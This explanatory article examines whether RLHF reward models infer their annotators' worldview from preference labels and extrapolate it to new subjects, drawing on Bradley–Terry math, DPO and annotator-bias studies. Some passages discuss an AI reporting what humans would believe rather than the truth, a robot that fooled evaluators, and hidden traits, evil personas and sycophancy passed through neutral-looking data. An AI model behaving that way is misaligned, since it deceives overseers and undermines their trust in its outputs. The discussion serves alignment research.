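# Do Reward Models Infer the Worldview of Their Annotators and Extrapolate It?

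## What is a reward model, and what does the hypothesis claim?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to an AI assistant's answers. To train it, developers have a person read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. Its scores then stand in for that person's judgment during the assistant's training, because a program can grade far more answers than people could read. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They used it early on for simulated robots and Atari games, then for narrow language tasks such as summarizing text, and later for general-purpose assistants.

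The people who make these choices are called annotators (many papers write "labelers" or "raters"). They judge answers on only a small sample of the subjects that users later raise, but a reward model scores any answer on any subject. One hypothesis is that a capable reward model infers what kind of people its annotators are and scores answers on new subjects as that kind of person would. The model would then have learned a worldview, meaning a set of opinions on different subjects where knowing some helps predict the others.

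### From choices to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail one version of this procedure, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. For each prompt (the text that a user submits), a contractor ranked four to nine answers. Ranking four answers produces six pairwise choices, and ranking nine produces 36. Each recorded choice between two answers to the same prompt is a preference label.

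Other teams show annotators two answers at a time and ask how much better one is, on a scale of five or eight steps. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a simple choice between the two answers before training. The chosen answer only has to be judged better than the other, so it may still be incorrect. The label also doesn't record the reason for the choice, and many different reasons can produce the same label.

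Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. They usually fine-tune it first, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, in this case good sample answers. Then they replace its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a prediction of the next word, with a small layer that turns the same internal state into a single number. Most of what a reward model can detect in a text therefore comes from the base model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) separates the base model's contribution from that of the reward training by freezing the base model and training only the small layer. The layer can then use only the features present in the base model's internal state, and the training comparisons determine which of those features raise or lower the reward.

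The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects scores to choices. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Lambert derives the formula above from a simpler idea. Each answer has a positive strength p, and A wins with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Setting p equal to e raised to the power r, then dividing top and bottom by p(A), gives the formula. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference of 1.5 gives A an 82% chance of winning. For each label, training penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty here is 0.20 if the annotator chose A and 1.70 if the annotator chose B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce such penalties. Adding ten points to both scores would change nothing, because only the difference between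 the scores of two answers to the same prompt matters.

Once the reward model is trained, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the assistant's answers close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with human labels. The reward model therefore scores answers that nobody has judged. These answers are usually about subjects similar to those in the labeled data, and the hypothesis concerns what happens when they are not.

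Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train the assistant on the preference labels directly, a method now known as DPO. They start from the fact that, for any reward function, the best assistant under the drift penalty has a known mathematical form. Turning that form around expresses the reward through the assistant's own probabilities:

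r(answer) = β · log( probability under the trained assistant / probability under the starting model ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here β sets the strength of the drift penalty. The extra term is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving a loss that developers can minimize without fitting a separate reward model. An assistant trained this way still contains an implicit reward model, since anyone can compute a score from the ratio of probabilities. The question about annotators therefore also applies to DPO, although an experiment on a DPO assistant gives only indirect evidence about a separate reward model.

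The annotator can also be a language model. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert describes AI feedback as the default and estimates that a human preference label costs between one and ten dollars or more, compared with less than a cent for a label from a language model. In a typical case, *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trained a reward model to grade stories using choices collected from language models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Several models voted on each pair, and only the pairs with high agreement were kept. Lambert writes that leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models. Lambert also cites a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. If a reward model can infer a worldview from labels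 at all, it may do so more easily when the annotator is a consistent AI, and the worldview it inferred would be the AI's.

### Three claims inside the hypothesis

Suppose a company asks annotators to compare answers to questions about only cooking and computer code, and trains a reward model on their labels. It then gives the model a question about immigration with two answers that are equally accurate, clear and long. One argues for admitting more people and the other for admitting fewer. Immigration is an unlabeled domain here, meaning a subject on which the training data contain no preference labels. The training penalty has no term for it, so two reward models that fit the cooking and coding labels equally well can rank the immigration answers in opposite orders.

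The hypothesis says what fixes the verdict, and it splits into three claims that researchers can test separately:

1. The reward model represents traits of its annotator population.
2. It uses those traits to score unlabeled domains.
3. It does both to a greater degree as it grows more capable.

The usual Bradley–Terry set-up does not explicitly represent the annotator traits in claim 1. It assumes that all annotators share one reward function, as *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) points out. That paper instead adds a hidden variable for each annotator, estimates it from several of that person's labels, and lets the score depend on it. In a 2023 talk, *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell raised the same difficulty: developers treat a preference between two summaries as a judgment of the summaries alone, but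 it may also depend on facts about the annotators that the reward model never observes. Claim 1 goes further and holds that an ordinary reward model, with no such variable and no record of who gave which label, still forms an estimate of its annotators, because some kinds of people are more likely than others to make certain choices. With anonymous labels and only one score to give, such a model could at most learn about the annotators as a group.

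It is also unclear whose traits the labels reflect. OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned partly to the researchers' own preferences. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls this role "extension", meaning that annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. A reward model trained on such labels might represent a company's guidelines more than the politics of the people who applied them.

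Claim 2 can be false even if claim 1 is true. For example, a reward model might represent its annotators as experienced programmers but use that only when scoring code. A model can also extrapolate, meaning apply a pattern learned from labels in some domains to a domain with no labels, without inferring a worldview. InstructGPT followed instructions in languages other than English and answered questions about code, although both were very rare in its training data. The simplest explanation is that it had learned what following an instruction looks like. For claim 2 to hold for the immigration answers, however, the model has to connect how people judge recipes and programs with how such people tend to think about immigration.

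That connection is the reason to expect claim 3. A more capable base model has learned more about which opinions go together and can infer more from weak clues. But it may also be better at separating the quality of a recipe from the tastes of whoever judged it, which could weaken the effect. A trend with size would also be inconclusive, because it can arise without any difference between groups of annotators. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found such a trend when comparing the Llama and Gemma families of language models, whose values generally differed more as the models grew.

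The hypothesis as a whole is a conjecture drawn from several lines of work, and no experiment has established it. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that seven open reward models match the survey answers of some demographic groups better than those of others, but it did not trace the match to the annotators. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that assistants fine-tuned on right-leaning economics answers moved right on most other subjects, including criminal justice and medicine, and that those fine-tuned on left-leaning answers moved left. However, that study tested assistants rather than reward models, and its training answers had a political slant, which cooking labels do not.

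The experiment closest to the running example gave a null result. *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs*, an informal write-up of a Stanford project, used DPO to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 neutral preference pairs from one country (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). None of the four showed a reliable tendency to match its own country's opinions on survey questions. With such a small model and so few labels, the experiment had little chance of detecting a subtle effect, so it counts only slightly against claim 2. It does not bear on claim 3, because it tested only one model size.

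### Three rival explanations

The most modest alternative is that the reward model learned only task quality. It gives high scores to recipes that work and code that runs, and in a new domain it still rewards accuracy, clarity, and direct answers. Some evidence from InstructGPT fits this account. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the excluded contractors 69.6% of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over to new people. But the excluded contractors belonged to the same team and worked from the same instructions, so any outlook the whole team shared would have carried over just as well.

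A reward model may instead have learned surface features that happen to correlate with opinions. Lambert lists length, formatting and the opening words of an answer among the known biases in preference data. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much even on simple questions. They suspected this was because they had told contractors to reward epistemic humility, which may have led the contractors to favor answers that hedged and the reward model to learn that preference. Suppose that the cooking and coding annotators like short, blunt answers, and that blunt writing is more common on one side of the immigration debate. The reward model will then favor that side without representing anything about the annotators' politics, but its scores could look exactly as they would if it had inferred a worldview.

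Fine-tuning on a subject unrelated to politics can also change a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a language model to support coastal sports teams and another to support southern ones. Both copies changed their answers to political questions, but there was no clear reason for the particular changes. A political shift after such training is therefore weak evidence of an inferred worldview unless it goes in the direction that the annotators' views would predict.

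The remaining alternative explanation is that the opinions come from the base model. A language model trained on a large part of the internet already assigns higher probability to some statements about immigration than to others, and training on cooking labels may leave those leanings unchanged. This explanation has direct experimental support: Christian and colleagues found that reward models built with the same preference data on different base models favored different values.

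For the immigration answers, the four accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Which immigration answer scores higher | Same base model, annotators with opposite politics | Same labels, different base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred worldview | The one the annotators would favor | The preference reverses or weakens | The preference stays, if the new model also knows which opinions go together |
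| Task quality only | Neither, since the answers are equally good | No change | No change |
| Surface features | The one whose style resembles the winning recipes and code | A change only if the new annotators like a different style | Little change |
| Left over from the base model | The one the base model already leaned toward | No change | The preference can change |

Replacing the annotators can separate the worldview account from the base-model account, but not from the surface-feature account, because people with different politics may also prefer different writing styles. To separate the worldview and surface-feature accounts, an experimenter has to rewrite the immigration answers so that both sides are in the same style, then check whether the reward model still prefers the same side.

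Several of these accounts can be true of the same reward model. The worldview account depends on the base model, because a reward model trained on cooking and coding labels could only have learned from its base model how opinions on immigration relate to anything else. On the worldview account, the reward model's leaning comes from the labels, which select among the many kinds of people the base model has learned about, whereas on the base-model account the leaning was already there before training on the labels.

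## How could a model that sees only choices learn who made them?

If different kinds of people choose differently, even anonymous labels carry some information about who gave them. Probability theory gives an exact rule for extracting that information. A real reward model may not follow this rule, but the rule shows what a model could learn from the labels and what the base model would have to know already.

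### The annotator as a hidden variable

Let z stand for the type of person who gave the labels. Nobody tells the reward model what z is, but an ideal reasoner could estimate it and use the estimate to predict a choice on a new subject:

P(choice on a new subject | data) = Σ_z P(choice | subject, z) · P(z | data)

P(z | data) is the probability of each type given the labels. To find it, the reasoner starts with how common each type is and multiplies by the probability that such a person would have made each recorded choice. P(choice | subject, z) is the probability that a person of type z would make a given choice on the new subject. The labels don't cover that subject, so this probability has to come from the base model. The formula also assumes that once the type is known, the old labels don't help predict the new choice.

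An invented example shows how quickly weak evidence adds up. Suppose there are two types, A and B, equally likely at first. Given two recipes that work equally well, A prefers the more formal one 55% of the time and B 45% of the time. Each choice of a formal recipe multiplies the odds of A by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each choice of an informal one divides them by the same number. If the annotators are all A, each label adds on average

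0.55 × ln(0.55/0.45) − 0.45 × ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.1 × ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.020 nats

to the logarithm of the odds. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.) After 100 labels the total is about 2.0, which means odds of about 7 to 1 for A. After 300 labels it is about 6.0, or odds of about 400 to 1. These are typical figures, and luck matters: roughly one set of 100 labels in seven would contain more informal choices than formal ones and favor B.

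Now suppose A favors one policy answer 80% of the time and B favors it 30% of the time. Before seeing any labels, the reasoner predicts that the annotators will choose this answer 55% of the time. After 100 recipe labels, the probability of A is about 0.88, and the prediction becomes 0.88 × 80% + 0.12 × 30%, or about 74%. With more labels, the prediction approaches 80% but can't exceed it, because that is how often A favors the answer.

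The effect disappears if the pool of annotators is half A and half B. Formal and informal recipes then win equally often, so the evidence cancels out and the prediction stays at 55%. The effect also disappears if the base model has learned no link between formality and politics. Such a model would give both types the same probability of favoring the policy answer, so even evidence that settled the type would not change the prediction.

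Real pools are mixtures, so the two-type calculation is overconfident when it assumes that all annotators share one type. Even in an evenly mixed pool, more than a third of 100-label sets would split at least as unevenly as 55 to 45 by chance, and a reasoner who made that assumption would infer odds of at least 7 to 1 in favor of one type. A more careful reasoner would estimate the share of A's. But ten extra percentage points of A's raise the rate of formal choices by only one point, so estimating the share with a standard error of five points takes about 10,000 labels. Many preference datasets are larger than that, and formality is only one of many things on which annotators might differ.

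Written guidelines can mislead the reasoner too. If a company tells every annotator to prefer formal answers, both types will do so at the same rate, and formality won't be evidence of their politics. A reasoner who didn't know about the guidelines would conclude that the annotators were A's. This mistake is realistic, since OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT worked from written instructions.

### Where the links between opinions come from

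Political scientists call the link between a person's opinions "constraint". *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) defined its static form as how well one can predict a person's other attitudes from one of them. In the formula above, static constraint makes P(choice | subject, z) differ from one type to another.

Logic explains little of the constraint between opinions. Converse argued that most of it is social, because a small number of people combine ideas into a system and others receive it as a package. They learn "what goes with what", often without learning why. An author's opinions in the first half of an essay help predict the words in the second half, so a base model can learn the same pairings from text, also without needing the reasons for them.

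Packages can also include views that a group's general traits would not suggest. Converse gives the example of the Shakers, a celibate religious community that dressed plainly and withdrew from politics. They prized labor-saving inventions and built an early washing machine, which would surprise a visitor who knew the Amish and expected the Shakers to distrust machines too. The visitor could predict this by recognizing them as Shakers and knowing about the group, but not by reasoning from general traits such as plainness and tradition.

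The links were weak in much of the public. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of voters, using a coefficient whose size shows how closely two opinions go together. Averages were:

| Opinions compared | Congressional candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
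| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Candidates' opinions on domestic and foreign policy were linked slightly more closely than the public's opinions on two domestic issues. Some of the patterns among candidates did not hold among the public. For example, candidates who favored federal aid to education tended to be internationalists, but Converse found that for the public it would have been more accurate to assume no connection between the two views.

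Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, cite evidence that constraint is stronger now than in Converse's day, though perhaps only among the politically engaged. They also cite an estimate that 20 to 40% of the US public hold constrained opinions. Their own experiments tested for dynamic constraint, in which a change in one opinion causes a change in another. They gave people information about one issue and measured their opinions on related issues, which barely changed, even among political elites.

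An ideal reasoner needs only the static kind, since it predicts opinions rather than trying to change them. But the experiments suggest that people seldom reason from one opinion to another, so it is less safe to assume that a pairing found in one country or decade will hold in another. For example, Converse notes that the American temperance movement once had important allies on the urban left but later seemed a natural part of the small-town right.

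Weak constraint limits how far any inference about annotators can move a reward model's score. If A and B favored the policy answer 57% and 53% of the time, instead of 80% and 30%, even knowing the type with certainty would move the prediction only from 55% to 57%. The base model may also have learned links between opinions that are too strong, because people who write about politics at length probably resemble Converse's candidates more than his voters. A model that learned from their writing could attribute to an annotator a consistent ideology that the annotator doesn't have.

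### Predicting what is true and predicting what people would believe

The ideal reasoner predicts what annotators would choose, which may not be the correct answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) drew a similar distinction using an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. One part of the system predicts what a security camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in place. People train the reporter on easy cases, where they can be confident of the answer.

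Two very different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates what the prediction model has inferred about the room into human terms. The "human simulator" answers with what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief steals the diamond and makes the camera show it still in place, the direct translator reports the theft and the human simulator says the diamond is safe. As long as people judge every training case correctly, the two have identical loss, and Christiano and colleagues consider it unclear which one gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights to reduce its loss) would find. If people make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

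Simplicity may also matter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict. The proposal fails where a human simulator is much simpler and faster than a direct translator, because the simulator can add random variation to its answers and still be simpler. Nobody knows which would be simpler inside a reward model, but a base model has already learned a lot about how people judge things.

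The distinction also applies well to factual subjects. A reward model for computer code could learn to reward programs that work or programs that an annotator would think work. Lang and Forré (2025) express this difference mathematically in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. The true value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The person's feedback uses the same weights but applies them to the features the person believes are present. In one early experiment they describe, evaluators watching a video rewarded a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. A developer who knows what the evaluators believed can still infer from their feedback that they valued grasping.

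Beliefs about the AI itself can also affect labels. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) found in a human study that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. For example, someone who trusts a self-driving car may prefer a short route along a cliff, while someone who doesn't may prefer a longer route. A reasoner estimating z could mistake this difference in beliefs for a lasting difference in values.

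The distinction applies less well to the immigration question. Its two answers are equally accurate, and people choose between them largely according to what they care about, so a direct translator has no hidden fact like the missing diamond to report. Christiano and colleagues also assume for simplicity that all humans reason about the world in the same way, so their human simulator doesn't need to work out whom it is simulating. The worldview hypothesis requires a simulator that works this out from labels on other subjects.

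### Shared features could produce the same result

Gradient descent does not have to make this inference. All the labels in an ordinary dataset come from the same pool of annotators, so z never varies during training and a model can fit every label without representing it. The labels may even contain a clear description of the chooser that training does not use. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows this for a related problem. Researchers told a language model to love a certain animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. A search for the instruction that best explained the numbers found the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. The search also worked on data that hardly changed the stated preferences of two Llama models until the researchers altered the training method.

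The same study searched for instructions that would explain preference labels. Researchers took the labels from pairs of answers on ordinary subjects, selected because a sycophantic or malicious model would favor the winning answer. For almost every model tested, at least one search recovered a recognizable description of the trait, while randomly chosen pairs gave almost nothing. The researchers kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs, so the signal was probably much stronger than any that human annotators would leave by accident.

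When training does change a model's behavior on a new subject, shared features can be enough to explain it. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the base model's features, r = w · h, where h is the list of features for an answer and w the list of weights. One training step on a recipe label changes the weights by

η (1 − p) (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model already gave to the annotator's choice. The gap between the scores of the two immigration answers then changes by

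η (1 − p) (h_chosen − h_rejected) · (h_1 − h_2)

where h_1 and h_2 are the features of the two immigration answers. The product is nonzero whenever the features that separate the two recipes overlap with those that separate the two immigration answers. Such an overlap is all that the surface-feature explanation needs, and it could arise simply because formal writing and one view of immigration tended to occur together in the text the base model learned from.

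Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, propose a general account of this kind. They treat each training example and each instruction to a model as a vector, a list of numbers, and approximate the logarithm of an answer's probability by the product of the two vectors. Most examples correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with any given instruction, even an unrelated one, and many slight positive correlations add up. To test this, they took preference pairs that contained no Spanish and kept those whose winning answer became relatively more likely when they told a model to respond in Spanish. A model trained on the selected pairs then answered in Spanish. The method also transmitted a liking for an animal and the persona of an evil ruler, so the effect isn't limited to personas. Lecture notes from MIT on the same framework suggest that such training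 amplifies tendencies already latent in the model, which fits the point that nothing transfers where the base model has learned no link.

In a more realistic case, nobody deliberately selected the pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Training OLMo-3-7B on preference pairs with DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%, although the pairs contained no examples of this behavior. In half of the data, a large model wrote every winning answer, and a small, much less sycophantic model wrote every losing one. Training on that half alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping its winners and losers gave 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples had little effect, so Blank and colleagues concluded that the signal was spread thinly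 across the dataset. However, the trait belonged to the models that wrote the answers, while the worldview hypothesis concerns the people who choose between them.

### Telling the two explanations apart

In the invented example, a shared-feature model stops changing once it predicts that formal recipes win 55% of the time, because its scores then fit the labels. If formality and politics overlap completely, and the two policy answers differ as much on the shared feature as the two recipes do, its policy prediction settles at about 60% and stays there as more labels arrive at the same rate. An ideal reasoner about z continues to 74% and then almost 80%, because more labels make it more certain of type A. An experimenter could therefore distinguish the explanations by holding the rate of formal choices at 55%, varying only the number of labels, and checking whether the policy scores keep moving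 after the recipe scores have settled.

Groups with unusual combinations of views offer another test. The Shakers, for example, favored plain dress and celibacy but welcomed new machines. Training on labels that favor plain dress and celibacy should lower the model's score for an answer praising new machines if the model only adds up features related to tradition, but raise it if the model has inferred that the annotators are Shakers. The two accounts are not fully distinct, because a single feature that tracked all the Shakers' opinions, including the unusual ones, would amount to a representation of Shakers.

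If a trained tendency spreads through shared features, it should also fade on subjects that the base model represents very differently from the training data, whereas an inferred type of person should affect any subject on which such people have a distinctive view, however remote. Fine-tuning an assistant on harmful material, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on other subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the answers of such assistants were less malicious the further a new question was from the training data in the base model's representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models told to play an evil character showed no such trend. If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to an evil character, the fine-tuned models should not have shown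 the trend either.

That result is evidence for shared features, with some caveats. Li and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which makes the trend look tighter than it would for single questions. For three of the four datasets, open-ended questions tended to lie closer to the training data, so part of the trend may come from how much freedom a question allowed.

Other studies find a role for something like character. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 120 models fine-tuned under different opening instructions, such as a request to be playful. The more an instruction moved the model's internal state away from its usual assistant character, the more the trained behavior stayed confined to that instruction (a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for another). When Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to respond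 to the playful instruction as it would by default, behaviors it later learned under that instruction spread more widely. This is evidence that training can change something shared across contexts, but their measure of a persona is an average of internal states and could equally reflect shared features. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more directly that fine-tuning instills dispositions at the level of character, but it describes its internal evidence as correlational and did not test preference training. Both studies concern the character a model adopts, and neither shows a model estimating the character of whoever labeled its data.

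### Should the effect grow with capability?

A stronger base model should estimate both factors in the formula better, because it knows more about people's opinions and is better at using weak clues. For P(choice | subject, z), researchers have measured how well language models predict one opinion from others. For P(z | data), the model has to combine clues scattered across a dataset. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned models on examples that each gave only indirect evidence of a hidden fact. The models could then state the fact and use it in new tasks without reasoning step by step, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. This is the best available evidence that ordinary training can produce something like the inference about z, although the tasks were built to have a definite hidden fact and involved no annotators.

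Evidence on how trained behavior spreads gives less reason to expect the effect to grow with model size. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one domain and measured the same behavior in others. After a standard transformation of the percentages, the rate in the new domain rose linearly with the rate in the training domain, and roughly the same line fitted all five models. A larger model that had learned the unsafe behavior equally well therefore showed it in new domains about as often as a smaller one. But the models ranged only from 7 to 14 billion parameters, and there were exceptions, such as a pair of domains where the slope was 0.16 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. The training answers also showed the behavior consistently, so learning it required little combining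 of weak clues.

The capacity of the fine-tuning may matter separately from model size. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* varied the number of independent directions in which training could change the weights. Allowing more directions increased transfer of the hidden trait when the model trained on preference pairs selected by the method of Aden-Ali and colleagues, but reduced it when the model trained on number sequences.

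Greater knowledge could also make the effect smaller. A stronger model may have learned that most people's opinions are only loosely linked, that its annotators are paid contractors following guidelines, and that a preference for formal recipes is weak evidence of someone's views on immigration. If the true link is weak, the stronger model should move its prediction from 55% to perhaps 57%, while a cruder one might jump to 74% based on a stereotype. An experiment on claim 3 therefore has to compare the model's scores with the annotators' actual opinions on the new subject. If it measured only the size of the shift, the cruder model would wrongly appear better at inferring those opinions.

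## Do preference labels reveal who gave them?

The recipe example is based on the assumption that some kinds of people make certain choices more often than others. Researchers have looked for real differences mostly on subjects such as insults, race and safety, where people's views are likely to matter. There is much less evidence on ordinary subjects.

### Clues in ratings and clues in writing

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 short posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were harmless posts in African American English, and five contained swearwords. Participants then answered questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave the prejudiced posts lower racism ratings (a correlation of −0.57), as did more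 conservative participants (−0.44). The belief scale accounted for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Race mattered less. Black participants found the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did, but not significantly more racist.

More conservative participants rated the prejudiced posts as less offensive but rated African American English and swearing as more offensive, so a habit of giving low ratings to everything can't explain the difference. The posts in African American English are the closest in the study to the cooking example because they were about topics like shoes and a home studio, and annotators' politics still affected the ratings.

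The links were weaker in a second study, which resembled ordinary annotation work. In it, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people rating each post. The coefficient for racist beliefs was −0.19 for racism ratings and −0.13 for offensiveness ratings, and political leaning had no clear association with ratings of the prejudiced posts. These numbers aren't directly comparable with the first study's, because the second study measured each belief with one question and analyzed single ratings instead of averages over five posts. Averaging probably explains part of the gap, because it removes much of the randomness in single ratings and so shows the effect of a belief more clearly.

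Models can also learn to recognize individual annotators, at least from their writing. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, to identify which crowdworker wrote each example in three datasets of language-understanding questions. On CommonsenseQA, it recognized the five most productive authors with F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MNLI, a much larger dataset with 380 authors, the scores stayed below 0.5. Giving the model each author's identity also raised its accuracy on the questions, from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and by less than two points on the other datasets. Training therefore favors identifying the author to some degree.

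A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so it gives far fewer clues about the annotator than a sentence gives about its author. But in some preference datasets the annotators also write the prompts, so a reward model trained on such data could learn about them from what they ask as well as from what they choose.

### PRISM and the annotators companies hire

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a dataset of human feedback that links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 participants were English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples matched to the census populations of the United Kingdom and the United States. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), the dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants rated the answers on a slider from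 1 to 100 that hid the number from them. Each conversation has one of three labels: unguided, where participants could raise any subject; values-guided, where the subject had to involve their values; or controversy-guided, where the subject had to be one people were likely to disagree about.

PRISM's 3,113 unguided conversations are the closest real equivalent of the cooking labels. But participants wrote their own prompts and rated only their own conversations, so two groups' ratings may differ because they asked about different things.

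Much less is known about the people who label data for AI companies, though InstructGPT's contractors are unusually well described. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched the research literature for datasets of safety ratings. Only eight of 1,062 candidates reported both demographics and where the raters came from. They describe most human-feedback datasets as geographically homogeneous, with PRISM as a notable exception.

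It is easier to infer what annotators are like from their labels when they have similar backgrounds, because they are more likely to push the labels in the same direction. PRISM's annotators are diverse, which makes the dataset useful for comparing groups but also means that a reward model trained on all of it should have less of a common outlook to infer.

### Group averages, single labels and whole pools

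Three questions about annotators are easy to confuse:

- Do groups differ on average?
- Does a person's group predict that person's label?
- Do many labels together identify the population they came from?

The answers can be yes, hardly, and yes, all for the same data.

Saakyan and colleagues tested their eight datasets for average differences between raters from different cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar answers to the World Values Survey. They checked whether a rater's zone helped to predict safety ratings after allowing for differences between individual raters and, where possible, between the rated items. It did in six of the eight datasets, and the count was also six after they added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity. The effects were usually small. Cultural zones accounted for about 5% of the variation between raters on average, with a range from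 under 1% to 18%.

Such averages can hide large differences on particular items. In six datasets, the researchers looked for items that raters from exactly one of four broad cultural groups would probably call unsafe. About 10% of items met this test. For example, all five raters from one group found a post attacking the Catholic Church harmful, while none of the eight from another did. Some groups had as few as three raters for an item, so chance probably accounts for part of the 10%. A stricter threshold reduced the share to about 3%. Still, a label on one of these items reveals much more about the annotator than a label on a typical item.

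Country is also a coarse way of dividing people. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Differences between demographic groups within a culture were nearly as large as differences between cultures (0.31 against 0.35 on the same measure). A reward model that inferred only its annotators' country would therefore miss much of the variation in their values.

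Knowing a participant's background barely helps to predict a single harm rating in PRISM. In the regression by Saakyan and colleagues, the type of conversation and the participant's familiarity with chatbots explain 2% of the variance in harm ratings. Adding ethnicity, age and gender raises this to 3%, and adding cultural zone raises it to about 4%, so background contributes about two percentage points. When the model also allows for differences between individual raters and between chatbots, it explains 43%. People differ a great deal, but mostly in ways that these categories don't capture. Descriptions of a person's values can predict ratings better than demographics do.

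Small effects can nevertheless be enough to identify a population. In the same PRISM data, women's harm ratings were on average 3.2 points lower than men's. The variance was about 136 between people of the same background and about 214 between ratings by the same person. Suppose a set of ratings comes either entirely from women or entirely from men, and a reasoner knows the average to expect from each. The reasoner picks the group whose expected average is closer. If m people give k ratings each, the standard error of their average is

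√(136/m + 214/(mk))

and, with normally distributed ratings, the chance of picking the right group is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below 1.6 divided by this standard error. (The 1.6 is half the difference between the groups.) This gives:

| Ratings available | Chance of picking the right group |
|---|---|
| One rating from one person | 53% |
| One rating each from 40 people | 71% |
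| 200 ratings each from 40 people | 81% |
| One rating each from 100 people | 80% |
| One rating each from 1,000 people | More than 99% |

One rating reveals almost nothing about who gave it, but ratings from a thousand people are nearly enough to identify what kind of people they are. The number of people matters more than the number of ratings. 8,000 ratings from 40 people are about as informative as 100 ratings from 100 people. More ratings from the same 40 people give a better estimate of those 40, but they can't show whether the 40 are typical of a larger group. A reward model trained on ratings from a small team of contractors may therefore learn the team's particular tastes much better than it learns what kind of people they are.

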